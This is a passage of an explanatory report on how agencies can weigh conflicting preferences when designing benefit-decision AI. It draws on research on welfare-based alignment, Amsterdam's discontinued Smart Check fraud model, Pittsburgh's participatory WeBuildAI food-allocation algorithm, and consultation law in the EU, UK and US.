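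Even a proportional share doesn't account for how much people care. In an earlier example, a stricter fraud check saved 80 non-claimants £2 a year each and cost 20 claimants £50 each, a net loss of £840. A system that followed the preference of a randomly chosen person would impose the check 80% of the time, for an average loss of £672. Deciding by coin toss would lose only £420 on average. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much of the achievable welfare can be lost by following a random person's preference. The worst case arises when a few people very strongly prefer one option and a large majority slightly prefers the other.

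If each person compares only one pair of options, an agency can't tell how strongly anyone prefers one over the other. The result is 50–50 if everyone is indifferent and picks at random, and also if half the people feel strongly one way and half the other. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population. An agency should therefore ask each person several questions and keep that person's answers linked.

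### Measuring a system by its impact

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose judging a system by its average effect on the things people care about. Suppose an agency's AI faces two questions equally often. Each person loses 8 points for every false rejection per 100 claims, while each day saved is worth 1 point to a claimant and 2 to a non-claimant.

| Question | Days saved | Extra false rejections | Value to a claimant | Value to a non-claimant |
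|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip a document check? | 10 | 2 | −6 | +4 |
| Phone applicants before refusing them? | −4 | −3 | +20 | +16 |

Both groups want the phone call, but they disagree about skipping the check. The AI can do either of these things always, never or some of the time. The method compares it with a system that tosses a coin for every question, so

impact = average over the questions of (probability of yes − ½) × effects of yes.

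If the AI always skips the check and always phones, the impact on days is ½ × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4) = 1.5, and the impact on false rejections is ½ × (0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3) = −0.25. These two numbers make up the impact vector. A person's welfare is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the weight that person gives it. This is 1.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.5 for a claimant and 1.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 5 for a non-claimant.

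Welfare is therefore a linear function of impact, so twice the impact gives twice the welfare. Welfare depends on a model's internal settings in a much more complicated way. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, apart from extreme cases, each achievable impact corresponds to exactly one version of the model. A designer can therefore choose the impact first and then find the model that produces it.

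The designer can also have the system maximise average welfare while keeping every person or group above a minimum level, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call harm-bounded alignment. The next table assumes that the AI always phones.

| Document check | A claimant's welfare | A non-claimant's welfare | Average (80/20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always skip | 3.5 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Skip half the time | 5 | 4 | 4.2 |
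| Never skip | 6.5 | 3 | 3.7 |

Without a guaranteed minimum for claimants, the agency would always skip the check. If it guarantees them at least 5, its best option is to skip the check half the time.

The floor has the same effect as giving claimants extra weight. Non-claimants have a weight of 0.8 and claimants 0.2, so skipping the check is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2 points. If claimants' weight rose to 0.533, skipping it would be worth 0 points, and skipping it half the time would be as good as any other policy. In the paper's notation, a floor raises a person's weight from *w* to *w* + *η*, where *η* is 0.333 in this case and would be zero if claimants were already above the floor.

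The earlier floor, which kept the setting within 3 points of what claimants want, gives the same setting as counting each claimant 6.7 times. If claimants were only 5% of the population, the floor would still give a setting of 5, but the agency would have to count each claimant almost 32 times to get the same result with weights. A floor therefore protects a small group more reliably than a fixed weight does.

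If the agency skipped the check half the time, two people with identical claims would be treated differently by chance. It could avoid this by never skipping the check, but that would be even worse for non-claimants. Or it could base the decision on a relevant difference between claims, for example by skipping the check only when tax records already confirm the applicant's income.

The framework can also remove the incentive to exaggerate by having each person vote yes or no on each question. The system then follows the votes, either by majority or in proportion. But this gives someone who might lose their home no more influence than someone who is mildly inconvenienced by paperwork.

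A floor covers only the effects the designer has listed. If the list leaves out the chance to speak to a person, claimants could lose that chance without falling below the floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that setting weights and floors concentrates power, but point out that whoever recruits the raters for ordinary training already has similar power.

### Tests on kidneys, food, moral dilemmas and chatbots

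Wojtowicz and colleagues tested their methods on four sets of real choices: which patient should receive a kidney, who should receive donated food, whom to spare in a trolley problem, and which of two chatbot answers is better. The food data came from 19 people involved in a food charity, and the chatbot data from 2,387 raters in five countries. The table shows how much of the highest achievable welfare was lost by copying a random person, and how well a model of each person's preferences predicted choices that weren't used to fit it.

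| Choices | Welfare lost by copying a random person | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Moral dilemmas | 41.8% | 60.1% |

In the kidney and food studies, people mostly agreed on which features should count in someone's favour but disagreed about how much each should count. In the moral dilemmas and chatbot choices, they often wanted opposite things. The disagreement between claimants and non-claimants resembles the one in the kidney and food studies, since both prefer faster and more accurate decisions but weigh speed differently.

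People who agree on whether each feature is good or bad can still want different options, because real options usually trade one good thing for another. The two groups disagree over the document check in this way. Copying a random person lost more welfare in the food choices than in the chatbot choices, even though people disagreed more fundamentally about the chatbots.

Maximising average welfare, training on pooled feedback and copying a random person each left some people in the chatbot data worse off than a coin toss would have. Setting floors, or minimum levels of welfare, prevented the worst outcomes but lowered the average, and most of that loss came from protecting a small number of people. An agency that gave every survey respondent a personal floor could end up adjusting its system to suit a few people who had clicked at random. A floor for each group is less vulnerable to this,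 and the same mathematics allows it.

The results for moral dilemmas are the least reliable. A model that predicts 60% of a person's choices is only slightly better than guessing, so some of the apparent disagreement may be noise. The kidney results are much more reliable. When Wojtowicz and colleagues allowed for more complicated preferences in the kidney data, they found that the simpler model had reduced welfare by only about 1%. None of the four datasets involved a benefits agency.

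### Which kind of pluralism suits a public rule?

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to reflect several sets of values instead of one average. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds: presenting the whole range of reasonable answers (Overton pluralism), adopting a particular perspective on request (steerable pluralism), and giving each answer as often as a chosen population would (distributional pluralism).

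Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets to illustrate three ways a model could respond to disagreement. It could set out the main positions, or answer on the basis that access for people with limited mobility comes first. Or, if 50% of residents wanted many more such streets, 30% wanted more with exemptions and 20% wanted no change, it could give those answers in the same proportions.

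A range of answers can't settle a claim, because the agency has to pay or refuse. A range is more useful earlier, when officials are choosing the setting and need to know what minorities think.

Matching the population's answers would be worse. The agency would apply a setting of 10 to a random 80% of claims and a setting of 2 to the other 20%. On average it would make 8.4 extra false rejections per 100 claims, the same as applying the pooled average to everybody, but people with identical claims would face different risks. Sorensen and colleagues warn that such randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control. Kim and colleagues recommend proportional results to stop a narrow majority taking everything and to limit what a group can gain by misreporting its views. That makes sense for recommendations, where variety does little harm, but a legal entitlement shouldn't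 depend on chance.

Matching the overall spread can also hide large errors about each group. In another example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer an option. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still predicts the correct overall figure of 50%.

If an agency steers the AI towards each claimant's own values, two people with identical claims could get different decisions, as they could in a lottery. The agency can instead steer the AI towards its own published policy and apply that to everyone. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) uses steering this way, to make models follow the policies of particular organisations. In one area it tested, models were about equally accurate but differed greatly in how well they followed the organisation's way of deciding. An agency that checked only the final decisions might therefore miss that its AI was not following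 part of the policy, such as a rule to make a phone call when a document is missing.

Steering towards a policy suits the principle of treating like cases alike, but somebody still has to choose the policy, using a rule like those in the first table. Steering towards the individual is better for things that don't affect the decision, such as a letter's language or level of detail.

### Automating approvals but not refusals

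Some agencies avoid part of the conflict by letting computers approve claims but not refuse them. Social Security Scotland, which runs Scotland's devolved benefits, automates decisions only when they favour the claimant, according to mygov.scot's *Automated decision making*. For example, a computer approves Scottish Child Payment applications that meet the criteria, and a caseworker assesses the rest.

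In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, having staff check only those that score above 80 misses 20 errors but shortens waits. At £700 per missed error and £3 per day of waiting saved, the errors cost £14,000 and the shorter waits are worth £28,200. The change is therefore better than checking everything by hand, even without counting the drop in wrongful refusals. With these figures, claimants and taxpayers no longer disagree about whether to automate, though they may still disagree about the threshold.

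Canada's immigration department, IRCC, similarly bars its tools from refusing an application or recommending refusal, according to its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026). Its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* says that officers can overturn a tool's approval, though for some types of application the whole approval is automatic. To check the system, the department sends some automatic approvals for full human review, according to its *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022).

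Automating only approvals can disadvantage people whose applications aren't automatically approved. An officer may become suspicious of an application because the computer didn't approve it, although IRCC trains officers not to treat this as a reason for suspicion. The department also uses a tool that learns from confirmed fraud cases to identify applications that may need more checks. The tool can't refuse anyone, but it could make some people wait longer. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* describes delays that disrupted weddings, pregnancies and job offers. The department's risk assessment rates the effects of such delays as moderate and reversible at most. The delays may have other causes, so they don't show that automation slowed anyone's application.

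Scottish Child Payment shows how average waiting times can mislead. Social Security Scotland introduced automatic approvals in November 2022, when it also extended the payment to children under 16 and applications surged. SPICe Spotlight's *Scottish Social Security* (2023), from the Scottish Parliament's researchers, reports that staff and computers dealt quickly with the applications they processed, but around 40,000 were still outstanding at the end of the year. The median processing time then rose from 16 working days in December to 51 in February, according to the agency's *Scottish Child Payment*.

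By the middle of 2025, the median processing time was back to 15 working days. The surge makes it impossible to say how much automation contributed. The median also covers only finished cases, so it can be short even while difficult ones pile up. Social Security Scotland's *Scottish Child Payment statistics to 30 September 2025* also shows that the agency refused 27% of the 19,205 applications it processed over six months. Its policy required caseworkers to make all of those roughly 5,200 refusals.

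A rule against automatic refusals may not last. New Zealand automatically renews an unemployment benefit only if the claimant has confirmed their circumstances and applied in time, according to Work and Income's *Automated Decision-Making for Jobseeker Support reapplications*. But the Salvation Army warned that a bill to expand automated decisions could lead to automated benefit sanctions (RNZ, 2025).

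### Letting claimants choose

Another way to avoid a single setting is to let each claimant choose between a person and a computer. Universal Credit claimants disagree about whether speed or accuracy matters more, so any single setting will disappoint many of them.

Letting claimants choose a person instead of the AI takes staff time. Suppose staff can decide 20,000 claims a year and the AI already sends them 15,000. If another 10,000 claimants a year ask for a person, the backlog will grow by 5,000 claims a year unless the agency hires more staff. People who can't wait would then have no real choice. Dishonest applicants could also pick whichever route was less likely to catch them, so both routes would need equally strict fraud checks.

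The nearest evidence on uptake comes from Scotland, where families who get Scottish Child Payment automatically receive two one-off grants for young children unless they opt out. Between April and September 2025, automatic awards made up 85% of payments of one grant and 94% of the other, according to Social Security Scotland's *Best Start Grant and Best Start Foods statistics to 30 September 2025*.

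High uptake doesn't mean that people chose. In Social Security Scotland's *Client experiences of automatic payments 2024*, 64% of respondents hadn't known they could opt out. Of these, 91% said they wouldn't have wanted to opt out and apply at a different time. Overall, 92% wanted more benefits to work this way. Some respondents gained money they would otherwise have missed. About 70 of the 569 hadn't known the payment was automatic and hadn't been planning to apply.

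Only 2% of those invited replied, and the agency invited only grant recipients, so the survey can't show how many people opted out. The computer also couldn't refuse them, so someone who opted out would mainly gain control over when the money arrived, which a few respondents wanted. An opt-out from a system that could refuse people might be much more popular.

### Different settings for different benefits

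An agency can also use different settings for different benefits while treating everyone who claims the same benefit alike. In the example of 1,000 claims, the cut-off was about £240 of harm per wrongful refusal. If that cut-off applied to every benefit, the lower fraud threshold might suit a small grant, where a wrongful refusal does £100 of harm, and the higher threshold might suit a benefit that is a family's main income, where it does £2,000.

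Social Security Scotland already uses different rules for different benefits. Parents must apply for Scottish Child Payment before the computer checks their claim, but they don't need to apply for the two linked grants. When people move from DWP's disability benefits to the Scottish ones, the computer makes the award only if their details match.

Separate settings mean more work for the agency, which has to test each one and explain why someone who claims two benefits faces two sets of rules. Claimants and non-claimants may still disagree about each benefit. The settings may also reflect the public's greater sympathy for disabled people than for unemployed people, unless the agency bases them on harm.

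## What happens when affected people help to design the system?

An agency can use a survey to learn what people want, but it still writes the questions and decides how to combine the answers. Some organisations have involved affected people, or groups that speak for them, in the design. Amsterdam showed a fraud-detection model to a council of welfare recipients and advocates, who told the city to stop. The city removed some variables and carried on. In Pittsburgh, a food charity's donors, volunteers and partner organisations built an algorithm with researchers, but there seems to be no published evidence that the charity ever used it to allocate real donations.

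### How Amsterdam's Smart Check worked

When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes turn up at their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The article reports a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

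The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials had the childcare benefits affair in mind, and wanted a model that would let them investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with errors. They projected it would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The model used 15 pieces of information from the population register and the city's application records. They covered the applicant's address, housing, income, assets and previous benefits, according to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official description of the tool. The final version left out gender, nationality and age, and the designers tried to avoid details such as postcodes that could stand in for ethnicity. The software showed which information had led it to flag an application. One employee then checked whether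 the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. A model trained on such a high share of these cases will tend to flag too many people unless its developers raise the threshold for flagging. The city set the threshold at 0.56.

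### What the Participation Council told the city

The Participation Council, a group of up to 15 residents and interest-group representatives, advised the city on work and welfare. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021. The staff explained the system's purpose, its data and their work on bias, and answered questions, according to openresearch.amsterdam, which gives the city's account. The members were still not persuaded after two more meetings.

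In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It thought treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and it objected to the city running algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. It also called the project disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. For every 100 applicants, the city would process the data of about 97 who had committed no fraud to find the 3 who had.

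The city reduced the number of variables and removed those that might discriminate, including age. That dealt with the objection about age, but no choice of variables could resolve the objection that the city shouldn't be scoring applicants at all. The council stopped taking part after six months, and development continued.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole Participation Council would ever have backed Smart Check, because its members felt too strongly about the benefits system and feared another scandal. He may be right, and if so, asking them for advice on the design could never have settled the disagreement. The Participation Council had no vote on whether the city should use such a model. The elected city councillors had little say either, because they first heard about the project in March 2023, the month the city planned to start the pilot.

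### Which applicants the model wrongly flagged

When the city's analysts ran the first version in May 2022, it wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. These results show that how unfair a model looks depends on the measure used.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
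| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but worse for Dutch applicants on the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. When two groups differ in how often their applications contain problems, narrowing the gap on one of these measures can widen it on another.

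The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Officials made this judgement about which harm matters most, although welfare recipients could have helped to make it without knowing anything about machine learning.

They then changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases worth investigating counted for more if they involved Western nationals and for less if they involved non-Western nationals. For the other cases, they did the reverse. In tests, this almost eliminated the gap between the two groups. But the model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that gap grew.

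### Two accounts of the 2023 pilot

The city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. City records and Lighthouse Reports differ on whether the pilot began in April or June, and the city and Lighthouse disagree much more about the results.

According to the city, Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the city couldn't tell from its analysis whether the model discriminated. The journalists found that the number of investigations rose, while the chance of an investigation finding a problem barely changed. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, the opposite of what happened in the first tests. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the model as "both biased and ineffective".

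The two accounts of bias can be reconciled. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women and 10% of the men, it would have wrongly flagged women 22% more often. That gap of 2.2 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so it could be due to chance. The model may have been biased against women, but a pilot of this size could easily have failed to show whether it was.

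The accounts of performance contradict each other. openresearch.amsterdam gives no figures for its claim. The city ran the journalists' tests on the real data and sent back totals, which the journalists published with their code. Their account is therefore more convincing, although it still relies on the city's numbers, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. Lighthouse Reports also suspects that the threshold was too low. The city could easily have raised it, which would have reduced investigations but not necessarily the differences between groups.

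In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot because the city couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. Officials roughly estimated that the project had cost €535,000.

The city decided to stop 20 months after the Participation Council had advised it to. The council had warned about discrimination early on, but the city tested the model anyway and stopped because of the results. The only clear effect of the council's advice was therefore on the choice of variables, although according to openresearch.amsterdam, citizen participation played a crucial role. The council ceased to exist in 2024.

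Applicants still didn't have a fair system after the project ended, because caseworkers went back to doing the first screening. The city's own tests had found that caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other people. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, told the journalists that the council had always called the old process discriminatory.

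She and other advocates wished the city had focused on rising living costs, the constant paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city to end the project, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. If officials had first asked recipients which problem to solve, they might have built that algorithm instead.

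### WeBuildAI: letting people's models vote

Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. In 2018, staff chose where each donation went by hand, often based on convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to a needier area could mean a longer drive.

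In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) set out to let the people involved with the charity settle this trade-off. They worked for a year with three staff members, six donors, eight recipient organisations and six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one).

The researchers chose eight factors from earlier interviews, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area and the time since an organisation's last donation. Each participant then looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get the food. Software used these choices to estimate how much weight the person gave each factor. Most participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand that awarded points for each factor.

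The 15 people who had both a model learned by the software and a rule of their own could choose which would represent them. Ten picked the learned model, and five picked their own rule. One man chose his rule even though it matched 76% of his answers in a new test and the learned model matched 90%. He thought a policy should come from principles rather than a series of individual decisions.

Whenever a donation arrived, each person's model would rank all the organisations that could take it. The system combined the rankings with the Borda count, one of the voting rules described earlier. Staff would see the top 12 organisations and how each group had ranked them, then make the final choice.

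Participants also said how much influence each group should have, and the researchers averaged their answers.

| Group | Models | Share of the vote | Share if every model counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 13% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 35% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 26% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 26% |

Each staff member's model therefore counted about five times as much as a recipient organisation's. Participants wanted this because staff run the service and know most about it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, who think influence should depend on what people stand to lose, would probably have given recipients the largest share.

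The people who eat the food had no models of their own. Lee and colleagues explain that these people knew little about how the deliveries worked and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. The experiments with claimants showed that outsiders can misjudge what a group wants even when they try to answer for it.

### Did the collective algorithm work?

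The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the staff's. The Gini index in the table is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one receives them all.

| Result | Staff | Collective algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
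| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median journey | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Donations can be spread more evenly simply by choosing recipients at random, which gave a Gini index of 32. The more impressive result is that the algorithm sent more food to poorer areas without making journeys longer. But *WeBuildAI* doesn't compare the algorithm with one designed by the researchers alone. The researchers might have done just as well by giving poverty and distance sensible weights, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement came from participation.

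Participation corrected the staff's belief that volunteers cared most about short journeys. Some volunteers gave just as much weight to recipients' needs. One staff member realised that she had probably been hearing mainly from those who complained. Every participant said that including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer, but one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

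Lee and colleagues planned to try the algorithm on live donations. In a spring 2026 lecture, one of the researchers still presented only the results from past data (Procaccia, 2026, *Social Choice and AI*). Since May 2025, the charity has used a different tool, a language model that sorts volunteers' comments and suggests which donors and recipients staff should contact (Raman, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *RescueLens*).

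People who help to design an algorithm influence who gets donations only if someone uses it. Another food charity's matching system did go live, in April 2024, but its designers chose the algorithm from theory and experiments, according to *Automating Food Drop* (2024). At that charity too, a few organisations received most of the food.

### Has anyone had a veto?

There seems to be no documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which benefit claimants had a binding vote or a veto over a public agency's AI system. Weaker forms of participation are common. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a review of 80 research papers, found that most projects asked people about particular details but didn't let them make the main design decisions.

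*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer map of 131 projects, found that people most often took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system or overseeing it, rather than in building the model. The map included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, so it can't show how common such influence is. Influence can also fall well short of a veto. Some Indigenous language projects come closer to one, because the community controls the licence for its data and can refuse permission to use it.

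Oakland, California, has one of the strongest American laws on public control of surveillance. A commission of residents gives advice on surveillance technology, but the elected city council must approve it, so the people whom the police watch have no power to refuse it themselves. The law also has an exception for "exigent circumstances". *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) reports that the activists who had campaigned for the law immediately saw this exception as a way for officials to avoid scrutiny.

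Participatory design began in Scandinavia as a way to give workers power over technology in their workplaces. In UTOPIA, an early project, trade unions backed a legal agreement about participation. Workers could bargain because employers needed their labour. An agency doesn't need claimants in the same way, and claimants who stop cooperating may lose their income, so somebody else would have to give them the power to refuse.

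Consultation rarely stops a project. Pandey and Saxena attribute this to agencies having to record participation in a form they can process, such as attendance figures and lists of comments. A request to change a variable fits that form easily, but a demand to abandon the project doesn't. Officials can then truthfully report that they consulted people and acted on the feedback.

Their evidence comes from 22 documents about three American systems, which they chose because participation had gone differently in each. It therefore can't show how often this happens or what officials said in private. But it fits Amsterdam well. In its account, the city counts removing the variables as a success for participation, even though the council had asked it to drop the whole experiment.

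### What separates influence from consultation

Both projects brought in participants after key decisions had been made. Amsterdam's officials went to the Participation Council about two years after they had begun designing Smart Check, when they had already settled its purpose. The Pittsburgh participants started earlier and set the algorithm's weights themselves, but the charity had already decided that it wanted an algorithm. To have a say in whether to build anything, people need to meet before the agency has chosen a solution. They need to meet again after a pilot, when there are results to judge.

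Giving affected people the power to refuse a system has drawbacks. A veto over a new system keeps the old one in place, however bad it is, and in Amsterdam the old one had its own biases. The views of fifteen council members also aren't proof of what the city's 35,000 or so welfare recipients want.

Under a milder rule, if a claimants' council called for a project to stop, elected politicians would have to vote in public before any test on real applications. Amsterdam's city councillors would then have had to decide in 2022 whether to go ahead, instead of hearing about the project when the pilot was about to start. The agency could also survey recipients to find out how widely they shared the objection, but the survey would have to let them reject the system altogether. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* argues that participation based on individual preferences can even hold back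 social justice.

Payment affects who can take part. Lee and colleagues offered $10 an hour for four or five sessions spread over a year, and eight of the 23 participants dropped out as their schedules or jobs changed. For *RescueLens*, the researchers paid the charity's organisers $30 for half an hour. People on benefits may also need money for travel and childcare, and the agency would have to make sure the payments didn't reduce their benefits.

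To judge a proposal properly, people need information about the existing system as well as the new one. Amsterdam's team explained the variables carefully, but the test that revealed the model's bias came two months after the council gave its advice. Members would have needed those results and the caseworkers' error rates. The results might not have changed their minds, since they already believed that the old process discriminated, but members could have pressed the city to fix that process too.

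A published reply makes it harder for an agency to record only the advice it liked. The agency would list each objection and explain what it had changed, or who had rejected the objection and why. Amsterdam's entry in the Algorithm Register, last edited in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use. The entry still includes claims from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally and assesses applications better than staff do, but it omits the council's advice to stop and the results of the pilot. The Pittsburgh system took a better approach by showing staff how each group had ranked an organisation every time they made a decision, so they would at least know if they were overruling the recipients.

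### What the law requires

Several laws make agencies think about the people whom an AI system affects, but few make agencies talk to them.

| Rule | Must the agency consult affected people? | What must it consider or do? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, fundamental rights impact assessment | No | Identify the groups likely to be affected and the risks to them |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Not specifically; it covers feedback from users and the public, where appropriate | Assess the likely effects of high-impact AI |
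| UK equality duty | Not in general | Consider the effects on people with protected characteristics |
| EU and UK data protection law | Where appropriate | Assess the risks of high-risk uses of personal data |

Under the EU AI Act, public bodies will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI, including systems that evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. The assessment must describe how the body will use the system, who is likely to be affected, how the system could harm them, how staff will oversee it and how people can complain. The Act's preamble says only that public bodies "could" involve representatives of affected groups. The duty to carry out assessments was due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027.

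In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI, assess its impact and give people a way to appeal. High-impact AI includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions about access to important government services. The memorandum also deals with feedback from "end users" and the public, but an end user may be the employee who operates the tool rather than the claimant whose case it scores. The 2024 memorandum it replaced explicitly told agencies to consult affected communities. Neither memorandum bound the states and counties that run much of the American welfare system.

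Britain's equality duty requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality. It covers characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability, but not being poor or claiming benefits. An agency may have to gather evidence to meet the duty, and asking people is one way to do so. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty by not doing enough to check whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court didn't require the force to get the agreement of the people it scanned.

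British courts are stricter when a public body chooses or is required to consult. It must ask people while its plans are at a formative stage, give them enough information and time to respond, and consider their answers conscientiously. These rules cover some of what was missing in Amsterdam, but they don't require the body to do what people ask.

Data protection law comes closest to a general duty to consult. When an organisation in the EU or the UK plans a high-risk use of personal data, it must assess the risks and, "where appropriate", seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. Amsterdam carried out such an assessment and a separate one on human rights, and asked the Participation Council for advice. The city could probably have met every consultation requirement in the table and still gone ahead with the pilot.
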